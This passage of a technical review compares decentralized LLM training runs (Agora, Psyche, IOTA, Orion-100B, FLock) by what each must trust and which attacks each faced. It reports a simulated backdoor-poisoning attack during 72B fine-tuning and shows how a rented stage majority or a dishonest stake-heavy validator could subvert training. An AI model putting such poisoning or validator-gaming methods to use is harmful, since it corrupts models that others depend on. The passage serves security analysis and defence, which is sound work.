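The experiments with injected faults covered only timeouts and sudden exits. In the public run, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The error stayed close to that of a data-centre reference run for the first 27,000 steps, which were all the reference run covered. Around step 40,000, many contributors left at once, and the error rose briefly before recovering. This is strong evidence that Agora tolerates crashes. Avraham and colleagues report no attack, so the run did not test Agora's resistance to false activations, parameters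 or counts.

### Vetted, rented and simulated participants

Other projects that trained large models gave outsiders a smaller role or none. Psyche, a project associated with Nous Research, trained a 40-billion-parameter model called Consilience over the internet. Lidin and colleagues list the run as open only to approved participants. Approval reduces the risk of Sybil attacks, but not the risk that an approved participant has a defective chip or turns dishonest.

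Macrocosmos tried open admission. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* proposed that validators continually measure each contributor's work and that contributors be paid in proportion. IOTA launched in June 2025 with a planned model of 15 billion parameters in five stages. Cruz writes that it "fell over almost immediately" because of overload and adversarial attacks. He doesn't describe the attacks or say how much of the failure they caused, but his is the clearest report of hostile contributors in any of these live runs.

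The company then carried out more than 700 controlled experiments before its largest run, Orion-100B, in 2026. The 100-billion-parameter model was trained on 48 processors that Macrocosmos had rented in five American data centres. The run lasted about two days and processed 1.1 billion tokens, roughly a thousandth as many as Covenant-72B. Because one party controlled all the machines, the run tested the speed and stability of a long pipeline but not its security against untrusted participants. Cruz lists untrusted participants as a later stage of the project.

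Cruz presents the low cost of joining as an advantage, since a single processor rents for about $1.25 an hour, but this would also make attacks cheaper. Orion-100B had three workers per stage. In an open run with the same layout, an attacker could rent two machines for about $2.50 an hour and hold a majority of one stage if both were assigned to it.

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) did include an attacker in *Scaling Decentralized Learning with FLock*, but it was simulated. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 72B, an existing language model, with eight simulated government agencies on one cluster of 64 processors. One agency tried to plant a backdoor. Without protection, the backdoor worked almost 90% of the time within 40 rounds. With FLock's validators, its success rate stayed near zero for 200 rounds.

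Cheng and colleagues attribute this result to validators who scored the updates and rejected the malicious ones. They do not explain how the validators recognized the backdoor, or whether they knew the trigger. The comparison also covered only methods without any defence, so it does not show how FLock compares with a robust average. (The 68% reduction in attack success that they emphasize is a different result, about prompts that try to make the finished model misbehave.)

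FLock's validators deposit tokens, and larger deposits carry more weight. Suppose two honest validators with 20 tokens each give an update 0.9, and a dishonest one with 60 tokens gives it 0.1. The combined score is

(20 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.9 + 60 × 0.1) / 100 = 0.42

FLock pays validators more if their scores are close to the combined score. The dishonest validator is 0.32 from the combined score and the honest ones are 0.48 from it, so the system rates the dishonest one as the most accurate. The deposits protect the run only if honest validators hold most of the tokens.

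### Where trust remains

| Run | Who took part | What the run still had to trust | Attacks reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templar, 1.2B | Anyone | The validator with the largest deposit; cloud storage | Byzantine contributors, without details |
| Covenant-72B | Anyone with eight B200 processors | The validator; the developers' recipe; cloud storage | Suspected copying, but no confirmed attack |
| Psyche Consilience | Approved participants, according to Lidin and colleagues | Whoever approved them, and the participants themselves | None in Lidin and colleagues' account |
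| IOTA launch, 2025 | Anyone | The validators | Yes; the system failed under attacks and overload |
| Orion-100B | Only machines rented by Macrocosmos | Macrocosmos and its cloud providers | None, and no outsiders took part |
| Pluralis-8B | Anyone with suitable hardware, about 60 machines at a time | Pluralis for admission, texts, the first and last stages and averaging; contributors for correct signals, parameters and sample counts | None |
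| FLock, 72B | Eight simulated agencies on one cluster | Validators holding most of the deposits | One scripted backdoor attack, which failed |
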